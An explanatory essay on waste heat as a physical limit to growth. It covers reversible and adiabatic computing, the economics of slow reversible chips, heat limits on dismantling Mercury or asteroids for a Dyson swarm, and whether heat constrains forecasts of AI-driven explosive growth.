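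An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, so that it stays only slightly ahead of the wire's. For a wire with capacitance *C*, resistance *R* and final voltage *V*, charged by a steady current over a time *t*, the current is *CV/t*. The heat is the current squared, times the resistance, times the duration:

heat = *C* × *V*² × (*RC* ÷ *t*)

Sudden charging releases ½*CV*² as heat. If *RC* is one picosecond (a trillionth of a second), charging the wire gradually over 100 picoseconds releases a fiftieth as much. The rest of the energy stays on the wire, and lowering the supply voltage gradually draws it back. A resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, can supply the rising and falling voltage and store the returned energy for the next cycle.

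Recovering charge gently and computing reversibly depend on each other. To draw the charge back gently, the circuit needs a path out of the wire that matches the wire's value. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such circuits, points out that no such path exists unless the circuit can undo the calculation that put the charge there. Discarding a bit therefore dissipates the full energy of the signal, far more than Landauer's minimum. Reversible logic could therefore help today's chips, even though they release millions of times more heat than the Landauer limit.

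Designers must also never switch a transistor on while there is a voltage across it, or off while current is flowing through it, according to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021). Even occasional violations release bursts of heat that running the circuit more slowly won't remove.

### The square-root law

Heat per operation is proportional to speed in an adiabatic chip. A chip at half speed releases half as much heat per operation and does half as many operations per second, so it uses a quarter of the power. For *N* chips running at speed *f*, with a constant *k* that depends on the technology:

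heat = *N* × *k* × *f*²

computation = *N* × *f* = √(*N* × heat ÷ *k*)

Halving a reversible chip's clock speed cuts its power by a factor of four and the energy it uses for a given amount of work by half. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that the energy falls by a factor of four, but that is true only of power. She is right that twice as many chips at half speed would do the same work on half the power. Four times as many would give off the same heat as the original chips and do twice as much work.

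The table applies this to a heat allowance of 100 terawatts. It assumes that reversible chips at full speed match a Rubin data centre's 14 trillion operations per joule and 2.5 kilowatts per chip, and that each chip needs 20 kilograms of equipment, about as much as in today's AI servers.

| Clock speed | Chips | Heat per chip | Operations per second | Mass of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40 billion | 2,500 W | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.8 billion tonnes |
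| Half | 160 billion | 625 W | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 billion tonnes |
| A tenth | 4 trillion | 25 W | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 80 billion tonnes |
| A hundredth | 400 trillion | 0.25 W | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 8 trillion tonnes |

A hundredfold gain takes ten thousand times as much equipment, enough to put 54 kilograms on every square metre of the world's land. Conventional chips at the limit Ho and colleagues estimate would do about three times as much computation as the last row, with no more chips than the first row. Improving ordinary chips therefore takes less equipment for the first few-hundredfold gain, and slowing chips down matters more after that.

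If the number of chips doubled every month under a fixed heat allowance, computation would double every two months. After a year there would be 4,096 times as many chips, each running at a sixty-fourth of its original speed, so together they would do 64 times as much computation. If the heat allowance also grew, computation would grow at the average of the growth rates of the chips and the heat allowance.

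### When a reversible machine does more per unit of surface

Heat leaves a machine through its surface, but chips can fill its volume. In *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers* (1997), Frank and Knight worked out what this means for very large or very dense computers. Michael Frank now works at Vaire.

An ordinary computer's maximum processing rate is the rate at which its surface can shed heat divided by the heat released per operation. Once the computer reaches that limit, putting more chips inside it doesn't increase its processing rate. *Limit on Processing Rate in Irreversible Computers*, a summary of the argument, states that processing rate scales with surface area, not volume.

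A reversible machine can use its inside, because the extra devices let all of them run more slowly. *Limit of Processing Rate in Reversible Machines* gives the size at which this pays off. In terms of heat, a cube of width *d* does more computing than an ordinary machine when:

*d* > *F* × *b* × *v* ÷ *E*²

*F* is the heat each square metre of surface can shed, *v* is the volume of one device, and *E* is the heat per operation in the ordinary machine. The constant *b* is the reversible device's heat per operation multiplied by the time the operation takes.

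Suppose that ordinary and reversible devices each occupy one cubic micrometre and release one femtojoule per operation at a billion operations a second, and that the machine's surface can shed 100 watts per square centimetre. The break-even width is then one micrometre, the thickness of a single layer of devices. A reversible cube one centimetre wide would hold 10,000 layers running at a hundredth of full speed, so it would do 100 times as much computing as an ordinary machine of the same size. If the reversible device were ten times as large by volume and released ten times as much heat at the same speed, the break-even width would be 0.1 millimetres and the one-centimetre cube would do ten times as much computing as the ordinary machine.

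Frank (1999), in *Reversibility for Efficient Computing*, also found that the advantage grows with the square root of the width. The thesis also proves that reversible programs are less efficient than ordinary ones if producing heat carries no penalty. So reversible computing is worthwhile only if heat is expensive or hard to remove.

### What reversibility costs

Running a program forwards and then backwards takes about twice as many steps as running it once, and the computer must store every intermediate result until it reverses. Bennett showed in *Time/Space Trade-offs for Reversible Computation* (1989) how to save memory by storing occasional checkpoints and undoing them early. The computer runs to the program's midpoint, saves a checkpoint, continues to the end, and then repeats the first half in reverse to clear the checkpoint. If each half is split the same way, and so on, each doubling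 of the program's length triples the work but adds only one checkpoint. A program with 1,024 segments then takes 59,049 segment runs instead of 1,024, but stores about 11 checkpoints instead of 1,024.

A reversible program that needs three times as many operations as the original takes nine times as many chips to match its output while producing the same heat, because the number of chips grows with the square of the number of operations. A designer with plenty of memory would avoid most of this penalty by using Bennett's simplest method, which needs only about twice the operations and so about four times the chips. *RENESIS* suggests that reversible circuits best suit highly repetitive calculations, which keep the hardware busy. Much of the arithmetic in AI models is repetitive in this way.

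Running too slowly also wastes energy, because transistors leak charge over time. If charge takes a time *s* to settle and a time *L* to leak away, moving it over a time *t* loses roughly *s/t* of the energy to resistance and *t/L* to leakage. The total loss is smallest when *t* is the square root of *s* × *L*, where it equals twice the square root of *s/L*. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* gives a bound of this kind. With a settling time of one picosecond and a leakage time of one microsecond, the best value of *t* is one nanosecond, and the loss is 0.2 percent of the energy.

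The square-root law no longer holds beyond that point. Adding chips or running them more slowly would only add leakage, and total computation would again be proportional to the heat allowance. Leakage therefore sets a new heat limit on computing, which in this example is a few hundred times higher than the old one.

A resonator loses a fraction of its stored energy in each cycle, equal to about 6.3 divided by its quality factor. The small coils that fit on an ordinary chip have quality factors of around 10 to 20, so they lose a third to two-thirds of the energy each cycle, however slowly the logic runs. Recovering 99 percent would require a quality factor above 600. Researchers have proposed using tiny vibrating mechanical parts or superconducting coils to achieve this.

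Correcting an error means finding out which bit flipped, and the computer must eventually erase that information. The unavoidable heat is small if errors are rare. With one error in every 10¹⁵ operations and 100 bits to erase each time, the minimum heat averages a ten-trillionth of the Landauer limit per operation. But some errors, such as those from cosmic rays, depend on elapsed time, so a chip running at a hundredth of full speed would suffer a hundred times as many of these per operation.

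**Serial speed.** Adding chips doesn't speed up steps that have to happen one after another. At a hundredth of the clock speed, a chatbot that writes 50 words a second would write one word every two seconds, unless its designers could spread the work for each word over more chips. An economy of AI workers on slow reversible chips could have many more workers, but each would think more slowly. That could slow research on problems that don't divide easily among many workers.

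### What engineers have built

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, contains a resonator and simple reversible circuits made in an ordinary 22-nanometre process. *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* (Kahn, May 2025) reported the company's claim that initial tests showed an energy saving of 50 percent. Later figures for actual logic were lower. *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, in Science News, reports that in an August test the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation.

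Vaire measures its progress with a recovery factor, the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1. According to Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, the share of energy recovered is one minus the inverse of this factor. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports a factor of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, compared with 2 in simulation. The factors of 1.77 and 1.41 correspond to recovering 44 and 29 percent of the energy.

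A 29 percent saving equals about one year of ordinary industry progress, at Epoch AI's rate of 40 percent more computation per joule each year. Reversible chips will have to do much better to compete, because 22-nanometre manufacturing is more than a decade old and today's AI chips use far more advanced processes. Earlier design studies predicted larger savings. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) calculated that adiabatic circuits could cut switching energy about tenfold, using a deliberately pessimistic model of 32-nanometre transistors.

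The result is still useful because, according to Frank in Science News, Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with this kind of power supply on the chip itself. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, said that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*). The second chip is supposed to have better logic and to compete on performance, power and area. As of September 2026, Vaire's website listed no results from it.

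Frank's own designs aim for much larger savings. *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020) describes circuits that obey both transistor rules at every step, using eight overlapping supply waveforms. A signal takes one ramp to pass through each stage, and the circuit can accept new data every eight ramps. The design would need a manufacturing process with much lower leakage than those used for AI chips.

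Superconducting circuits avoid electrical resistance. In *Reversible Logic Gate Using Adiabatic Superconducting Devices* (2014), Takeuchi, Yamanashi and Yoshikawa demonstrated a logically and physically reversible gate. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (2025) and *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) propose using superconducting coils as resonators for transistor circuits. These coils store energy mainly in the motion of the electrons, so a small coil can do the job of a much larger one.

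Refrigeration offsets much of the gain. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that dissipates an estimated five times the Landauer limit per flip at −269 °C. The bit is not reversible logic, but it has the same cooling problem. Even with an ideal refrigerator, the bit and refrigerator together would release five times the room-temperature limit per flip. Real refrigerators at −269 °C need several hundred watts or more for each watt they remove, so the claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips would shrink to perhaps a thousandfold.

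### An economy that runs on reversible chips

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, considers such an economy in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines that software copies of human brains, which he calls ems, do nearly all the work, and that the economy doubles about once a month. An em's main living cost is computation. Hanson expects ems to run largely on reversible hardware, because conventional computers will have run out of ways to save energy.

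The owner of a reversible chip can choose its speed. Running fast spreads the price of the chip over more operations, but it also raises the energy and cooling needed for each one:

cost per operation = hardware cost ÷ speed + heat cost × speed

The total cost per operation is lowest when hardware costs as much as energy and cooling, so Hanson's ems spend about equally on the two. If hardware then becomes four times cheaper, the owner buys more chips, runs them at half speed, and pays half as much per operation. Computation therefore gets cheaper only half as fast as hardware does. Conventional chips at their efficiency limit would do worse, because their energy and cooling cost per operation would stop falling.

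At today's prices, running reversible chips slowly wouldn't save money. Ho and colleagues put five years of electricity for an H100 at about a tenth of the chip's price, so if an H100 were reversible, it would be cheapest to run at about three times its normal speed. Running it below its normal speed would save money only if electricity became more than ten times as expensive relative to hardware. A strict limit on waste heat could have that effect, because companies would bid up the price of permission to release it.

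In orbital data centres, the case for reversible chips depends heavily on their price. Suppose solar arrays and radiators weigh 17 kilograms per kilowatt, as Forethought's figures suggest, and chips weigh 2. Running reversible chips at about a third of full speed would cut the weight for a given amount of computation by nearly 40 percent. For a one-gigawatt station, that would save about 7,300 tonnes, or $1.8 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram. But it would take nearly three times as many chips, at an extra cost of about $49 billion. Slower chips would make sense in orbit only if they became dozens of times cheaper.

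Robot factories might make them that cheap, but making hardware also releases heat. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, which is probably too low for chips, building the 80 billion tonnes of equipment needed for a tenfold gain would release 100 terawatts of heat for two and a half years. Building the 8 trillion tonnes needed for a hundredfold gain would release heat at that rate for 250 years. Nearly reversible chemistry, which Drexler thought might release a thousandth as much heat, would cut the 250 years to three months, but no one has designed a factory that works that way.

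A government could allow another 100 terawatts for construction, but that would be enough to build only about 2.6 billion tonnes of equipment a month. Hardware would then grow by the same amount each month instead of doubling. Computation would grow with the square root of time, so quadrupling the years of construction would only double it. Building the chips in space would avoid this limit, as long as the factories there had enough metal and radiators.

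## Taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm

The best-known plan for a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would take Mercury apart in 31 years. The plan ignores the heat this would release on the planet's surface. If the surface had to stay below 2,000 K, taking Mercury apart would take about 1,400 years. Using lighter collectors, or asteroids instead of Mercury, could shorten the time to decades.

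### The plan

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) sets out the plan as part of an argument about why nobody has seen aliens. The paper aims to show that a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, using the swarm for power. The most demanding version of the launch would use all of the swarm's power for six hours.

They call their method exploratory engineering, designing things that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. They assume that people will learn to copy anything that happens in nature, including self-replication, and that machines can do any task that can be done. Epoch AI calls the plan a striking example of the method. The method has worked before. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, and one did 41 years later.

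Mercury is mostly metal and orbits close to the Sun. A sphere at its distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. If half the planet's mass became collectors, they would weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as much as iron half a millimetre thick. Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which would power mines and electromagnetic launchers. Factories would turn the launched material into collectors, which would beam power back to Mercury to launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

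- a third of the sunlight that the collectors intercept reaches Mercury as usable power;
- a tenth of that power lifts material into space, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes on mining, chemistry and losses;
- turning material into collectors and moving them into the right orbit takes five years;
- half of Mercury's material is suitable.

On these assumptions the planet is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

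### Counting the doublings

The swarm doubles about every eight months, though some readers take the five years to be the doubling time. In the discussion following *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on who might come to control the Sun's energy, its author makes this mistake. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector intercepts 9,159 watts, and about 305 of those go into lifting. It supplies enough energy to launch material for another square metre in 2.7 days, and for nearly 700 in five years. The five-year wait is what limits the growth, and if it were one year, the whole job would take about nine years.

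The table counts doublings from the 20 terawatts that the world uses now.

| Power | Doublings from today | Time at eight months each | Time at one month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 terawatts (1 °C of warming on Earth) | 5 | 3 years | 5 months |
| 7 × 10¹⁹ watts (all the heat Mercury can shed at 2,000 K) | 22 | 14 years | 22 months |
| 10²⁴ watts (the plan's power as the last of Mercury leaves) | 36 | 24 years | 3 years |
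| 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts (the Sun's whole output) | 44 | 29 years | 3.7 years |

The plan starts from only 3 gigawatts, about 13 doublings below the world's current power use, so it takes longer than the table suggests. A swarm that is 0.1 percent complete needs only ten more doublings to be finished.

### Whether that much power can reach Mercury

On the forum LessWrong, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cited the plan as evidence that fast swarm construction would not break any law of physics. A critic writing as weverka replied that the plan does break one, because no arrangement of mirrors and lenses can make sunlight brighter than it is at the Sun's surface. If one could, it could heat a target hotter than the Sun, and an engine running between the two would produce free energy.

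By this argument, weverka estimated that at most about 10¹⁵ watts could reach Mercury, a billionth of what the plan needs. That figure is far too low because it assumes the Sun is half a million times as wide as Mercury, when it is about 285 times as wide. Mirrors could heat Mercury's whole surface to the Sun's 5,800 K, which takes 5 × 10²¹ watts. The plan's final 10²⁴ watts is still about 200 times that.

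Sandberg answered that the collectors would turn sunlight into electricity and send it as microwaves to receiving antennas on Mercury, rather than focus sunlight on the planet. Each conversion loses some energy, but the losses are far too small to change the conclusion.

Weverka objected that the second law of thermodynamics covers every method, not only mirrors. Kokotajlo pointed out that laboratories already make matter hotter than the Sun, using electricity that could come from solar panels. Kokotajlo was right, because the second law lets energy flow to a hotter body as long as enough heat also flows to a colder one. The collectors would shed two-thirds of the sunlight they caught into cold space as heat.

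A better objection followed, that most of the power reaching Mercury would end up as heat there and melt the machinery. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a real problem and asked for a revised plan that addressed it.

The objection about heat predates Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Eugene Leitl raised it against an earlier scheme to dismantle Mercury in 11 days with beamed solar power, arguing that the planet's surface is already hot for machines and that a little more heat would make it intolerable. Bradbury (1999) defended the scheme in *SPACE*, a message to a mailing list. Armstrong and Sandberg, whose plan drew on Bradbury's unpublished analysis, mention the problem of cooling the planet's core but not its surface.

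### The heat objection in numbers

A blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, uses the Stefan-Boltzmann law to calculate how hot Mercury's surface, which covers 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres, would get. At the plan's final power of 10²⁴ watts, with nine-tenths becoming heat on the ground, the surface would reach about 21,000 K, well above iron's boiling point of around 3,000 K. If the Sun's whole output arrived there and became heat, far more than the plan ever sends, the surface would settle at about 97,000 K.

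The calculation can also start from a temperature the machines could survive and work out how long the job would take. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The post assumes that launching is 50 percent efficient, higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's 10 percent, so each joule used to lift material produces another joule of waste heat.

| Surface temperature | What happens there | Heat shed (watts) | Time, if the planet kept its size | Time, allowing for shrinking |
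|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Rock stays solid | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 13,000 years | 22,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron melt | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 840 years | 1,400 years |
| 3,000 K | Rock and iron boil | 3 × 10²⁰ | 166 years | 280 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant solids melt | 1 × 10²¹ | 53 years | 87 years |

The last column corrects for the planet getting smaller. As Mercury shrinks, its surface area falls with the square of its radius, and so does the energy needed to lift a kilogram off it. The two effects cancel, so at a fixed temperature the planet loses mass at a constant rate:

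kilograms per second = 3 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴ ÷ (*G* × density)

*G* is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, and 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. At 2,000 K, the formula gives about 7.5 billion tonnes a second.

That is slow only compared with the size of the planet. Collectors made from one year's launches at 2,000 K would deliver 9 × 10²² watts, more than four billion times the power the world uses now. The heat limit stops exponential growth only at an enormous scale. Growth then slows, as it does for Freitas's replicators at their temperature limit, and the last doubling would take about 700 years.

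### Replies that help only a little

A launcher that was 90 percent efficient would release a ninth as much heat per joule of lifting, which would cut the 1,400 years to about 155. At 99 percent, the time would fall to 14 years. But the whole chain would have to be that efficient, including the antennas that receive the power, which the post's author expects to run hottest of all. At Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 10 percent, the time would rise to more than 12,000 years, unless orbiting factories did most of the processing.

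Very efficient launchers would also let the cargo carry off all the waste heat. Rock launched 1,000 K hotter than it was mined carries away about 0.5 megajoules per kilogram, which is roughly what a 95 percent efficient launch chain would lose. Even then, clearing the planet in four years would mean digging more than a kilometre deeper each day across the whole surface. That would take roughly 200 megawatts of launch power per square metre, and it is hard to imagine machinery compact enough to supply it.

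Warming all of Mercury by 1,500 K would absorb about 2.5 × 10²⁹ joules, only a seventh of the waste heat from launching its material at 50% efficiency. But at the rate heat moves through rock, it would penetrate only about 40 metres in thirty years.

Radiators could sit above the surface on towers or on orbital rings, which are bands of material circling the planet fast enough to hold up a stationary platform. Radiators with ten times Mercury's surface area, also running at 2,000 K, would cut the disassembly time about tenfold. To match the original plan's 10²⁴ watts, radiators at 1,000 K that emitted from both faces would need about 100,000 times Mercury's surface area. If each kilogram of coolant carried half a megajoule, the pumps would have to move Mercury's mass in coolant every two days.

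Heating Mercury with sunlight until it boils away could lift its material into space without launchers. At 97,000 K, iron atoms would move at an average of 6,000 metres a second, well above Mercury's escape velocity of about 4,300. But this would take a large part of the Sun's output, so only a civilisation that already had a swarm could do it, and it would still need a way to catch the vapour.

The post also suggests throwing rock a few hundred metres up, where heavy scoops on fast orbits would catch it. The heat of the collision would stay in the scoops, which could radiate it away far from the mines. Nobody has worked out how large the scoops would need to be to survive the impact.

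### Lighter collectors

The original plan uses half of Mercury because that much material is available. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. An iron film that thin weighs about 8 grams per square metre, roughly 1/500 of the plan's average.

Collectors also have a natural minimum weight of about 0.78 grams per square metre, at which the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity. They balance at any distance because both weaken with the square of distance, so a sheet of that weight would hang in place without orbiting. Drexler pointed this out to Sandberg, who now prefers such foils to the heavier collectors.

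Launch time is proportional to the mass launched. The table keeps the assumptions of half-efficient launching and half-usable material.

| Weight per square metre | Share of Mercury needed | Launch time at 2,000 K | Launch time at 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 kg (the original plan) | All | 1,400 years | 22,000 years |
| 100 g | 2.5 percent | 36 years | 570 years |
| 8 g (iron film alone) | 0.2 percent | 2.8 years | 45 years |
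| 0.78 g (balanced by sunlight) | 0.02 percent | 100 days | 4.4 years |

The lightest rows leave out the mass of the cooling equipment. A foil mirror only reflects light, so an engine has to turn that light into power. If a third of the light becomes electricity, the engine must shed about 6,100 watts of heat for each square metre of mirror. A radiator at 1,000 K that weighed 2.4 kilograms per square metre, like the lighter of Forethought's designs, would add about 130 grams per square metre of mirror. A working swarm would therefore weigh something like 100 grams per square metre of mirror unless its radiators were also foil.

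The full schedule includes the growth phase. Starting from 3 gigawatts and doubling every eight months, the project would reach the 2,000 K heat limit after about 23 years. Launching enough material for collectors of 100 grams per square metre would bring the total to about 60 years. With the bare iron film, the total would be about 26 years, slightly shorter than in the original plan. If the surface had to stay at 1,000 K, the totals would be about 590 years for the 100-gram collectors and 65 years for the film.

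### Asteroids

If heat from launching is the only limit, a planet and a small asteroid with the same density and temperature can lose the same mass each second, because the launch rate does not depend on radius. The time to take a body apart is therefore proportional to the cube of its radius. An asteroid with Mercury's density and a hundredth of its radius would take about eight days at 1,000 K, and under three years even at room temperature. Miners could also work on hundreds of asteroids at once.

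The material must be processed as well as lifted. Sandberg estimates that heating and melting silicon takes about 2.65 megajoules per kilogram, far more than the energy needed to escape from any asteroid. If the smelters sat on the asteroid, the need to shed their waste heat would limit how fast it could be taken apart. Factories could avoid this limit by launching raw rock and processing it in open space, where they would have room for as many hot radiators as they needed.

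The asteroid belt has a total mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than 1 percent of Mercury's. If half of the belt's mass were usable, it could make a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun only if the collectors weighed less than about 28 grams per square metre. At 100 grams per square metre, it would make a little over a quarter of a swarm, less than two doublings short of a complete one.

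Sunlight in the belt is also about fifty times weaker than at Mercury, but the five-year delay still limits growth more. Suppose processing a kilogram of rock takes 26.5 megajoules, ten times the energy needed to melt it. A collector in the belt weighing 100 grams per square metre would then supply the energy to make another in about a day. With the original five-year delay, the swarm would double every seven months and use up the belt in about 32 years. The smelters' radiators would weigh less than a thousandth of the finished swarm. Dismantling Ceres, the largest asteroid, would take about 25 years at 1,000 K, so it would lag behind the rest.

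This agrees with *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, which rebuilds Armstrong and Sandberg's model, tries it with asteroids and refining costs, and estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years. It presents this range as a subjective opinion, and the rebuilt model is unpublished.

Sandberg reached much the same view in the LessWrong exchange. He said that with foil collectors he would need only the largest asteroids and could leave Mercury alone. He thought waste heat might slow mining that was too concentrated, and gave that as a reason to work in the asteroid belt. He was more troubled by the scheduling problem of how many of each kind of machine to build at each moment.

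### Estimates of months or a few years

Sandberg had earlier calculated how fast a swarm could grow if energy were the only limit, in *What is the natural timescale for making a Dyson shell?* (2016). He multiplied the collectors' energy payback time by the natural logarithm of how many times their area has to grow. In his model a square metre supplies 300 watts, and making another takes about 40 megajoules, nearly all of it to lift one kilogram of material out of Earth's gravity, so the payback time is 37 hours. The area has to grow from a few hundred square metres to 2.8 × 10²³, so the logarithm is about 50 and the swarm takes 78 days to build.

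Heat greatly changes this answer. At 2,000 K, Earth could shed about 7.4 billion tonnes a second, roughly the same rate as Mercury, because the two planets are about equally dense. Lifting the material for Sandberg's shell would then take about 1,200 years, or 11 months if the shell were made of foil weighing 0.78 grams per square metre. Sandberg acknowledges that the heating would be "major", but adds that boiling a planet into space and catching the dust might be a good way to lift it. His conservative estimate for a swarm made from Mercury is 40 years.

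He also estimated the construction time from the size of the self-copying machines. Across living things and machine designs, the time to make a copy grows roughly with the fourth root of mass, from about half an hour for a bacterium-sized replicator to 5.6 years for a 100-tonne factory. At those rates, a light shell would take between 32 hours and 378 years, though he rules out the short end because the energy could not arrive that fast. He gives 250 years for a swarm that grows at 2 percent a year, the growth rate of the human economy. That is too short, because 44 doublings at 35 years each take about 1,500 years.

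Kokotajlo suggested on LessWrong that machines with a one-month doubling time could dismantle Mercury in six months. He scaled this down from the 31-year plan, which he believed had a five-year doubling time. In a later comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, he counted the doublings directly. A million-tonne colony would have to grow by about 14 orders of magnitude to match Mercury's mass, which takes about four years at one doubling a month.

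His arithmetic is right, and he said it ignored heat. If launching were 50% efficient and Mercury's surface were at 2,000 K, the colony would reach the heat limit after about three years, when its mass was a ten-thousandth of the planet's. Dismantling the rest of Mercury would then take 1,400 years.

He suggested that mining many cold asteroids might avoid the problem, and it would avoid the problem of launch heat. A million-tonne colony would need only 41 doublings, or about three and a half years, to grow to the mass of the asteroid belt. It would have to do nearly all its growing in the belt, since Sandberg estimates that the natural timescale for moving material the distance between Earth and the Sun is about a year. Moving the finished collectors inward to stronger sunlight would take another couple of years.

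## Testing the growth forecasts against the heat limits

Waste heat does not rule out explosive growth. The world economy could use thirty times as much energy as it does today before heat from fusion or fission plants eventually warmed the world by 1 °C, and the growth in most forecasts would probably meet some other obstacle first. But waste heat would prevent people from living comfortably on a planet with 10,000 terawatts of fusion-powered industry, and it would prevent machines from taking Mercury apart within a few years.

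### Why heat might seem to rule out explosive growth

The argument has four steps:

- Producing more takes more energy.
- Nearly all of that energy becomes heat.
- Earth can shed only a limited amount of extra heat.
- Fast growth therefore has to stop soon after it begins.

Producing more steel takes more energy, because the best plants can't get much more efficient. Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, argues that only a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels, can fuel growth in the long run. Forecasters of an industrial explosion expect robots to make the panels, and robots and energy to make more robots, which is one way to meet Lemoine's conditions.

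Services could produce far more value per unit of energy. The world economy produces about 17 cents of output for each megajoule it uses. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, today's chips could match a human brain on about 71 watts, or 0.26 megajoules an hour. An hour of skilled professional work that sells for $100 would then yield about $390 per megajoule, more than two thousand times the present average. The price of such work would fall sharply as it became plentiful, so measured output would rise by much less. Even so, the money value of output could grow greatly with little extra energy.

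Energy becomes heat, except for the fraction that new metal stores for a while. The limit of about 600 terawatts per degree applies to fusion, fission and fossil fuels, but solar panels on Earth would cause only about a third as much warming for the same power. Industry can also move off Earth.

The last step depends on what "soon" means. At 30 percent growth a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, power use would take 13 years to reach 600 terawatts, so the world would have had more than a decade of explosive growth by then. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and the heat limit gives little reason to lower that estimate.

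Energy payback doesn't rule out explosive growth either. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an online essay, estimates that solar panels with a payback time of one year would cap growth at about 100 percent a year if the economy kept using the same amount of electricity per dollar of output. The actual cap is nearer 170 percent, because growth compounds within the year. Both figures are far above 30 percent.

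### A sceptic's case

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (technosphere.blog, 2025), by the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath, defends the conclusion that heat rules out explosive growth. He points out that AI runs on computation, which gives off heat. This is his reply to economists, who have often treated knowledge as free, and to Silicon Valley's optimists, who accept that producing it has costs but expect AI to overcome them. Today's AI models rely on brute-force statistical learning, which erases enormous amounts of information. Real computers also work far from equilibrium, so in his view they cannot reach the Landauer limit even in theory. He suspects that large language models are especially prone to producing entropy.

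He doubts that AI could solve the problem by designing better computers. He writes that finding the best design is probably non-computable, meaning that no algorithm can be sure of finding it. An AI that tested every alternative would have to be more complex than all of them and test itself as well. Even if efficiency improved, people would use more computation and total heat would still rise. Faster product cycles would also use up more material. He concludes that explosive growth in AI can't cause explosive economic growth, because of "rapidly tightening thermodynamic constraints".

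That conclusion depends on a number he doesn't calculate. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is 0.15 percent of the world's energy use. By Carlsmith's central estimate, 100 terawatts would run more than a trillion brain equivalents on today's hardware, even though chips release millions of times more heat than the Landauer limit. Engineers have also improved chip efficiency by 30 to 40 percent a year without needing the best possible design.

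His point about rising use is better, because it is a good reason to expect that efficiency gains won't keep an economy below its heat ceiling. But more use also means more output, so the effect would bring the economy to the ceiling sooner without stopping its growth on the way.

He also asks whether anyone needs explosive growth, since software might create the wants it then satisfies. People could decide to limit growth for that reason, even if physics allowed more.

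### Fast takeoff through software alone

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three kinds of takeoff: one driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" one that needs both of these and many more chip factories. Better software adds no heat if it runs on the same chips. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, points out that some models matched the performance of earlier ones with 100 times less computation.

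The waste heat from all the AI data centres in the world at the end of 2025 would eventually warm the planet by about 0.00005 °C. Expanding them a hundredfold during a takeoff would raise this to about 0.005 °C. A software takeoff could therefore go from human-level AI to far stronger AI without coming near any limit on Earth's heat. A full-stack takeoff could reach a heat limit, but only after it had grown into an industrial explosion.

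### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly than the intelligence explosion, because building robots takes longer than copying software. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these gains could raise output roughly tenfold within a few years. Even if power use also rose tenfold, to 200 terawatts, the eventual warming from waste heat would be only about 0.3 °C.

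In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and double in number about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, with doubling times of days or weeks. The growth rate rises because robots get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar use the history of other industries to estimate that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

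This learning rate determines how fast the economy would be growing when it reached the heat ceiling. Suppose the first fully automated factories use 20 gigawatts, a thousandth of the world's power use, and take a year to double. Reaching 600 terawatts would take fifteen doublings.

| Robot doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time to reach 600 terawatts | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
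| 1 | 2 years | Half an hour |
| 3 | 5.8 years | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 8.8 years | 3 months |

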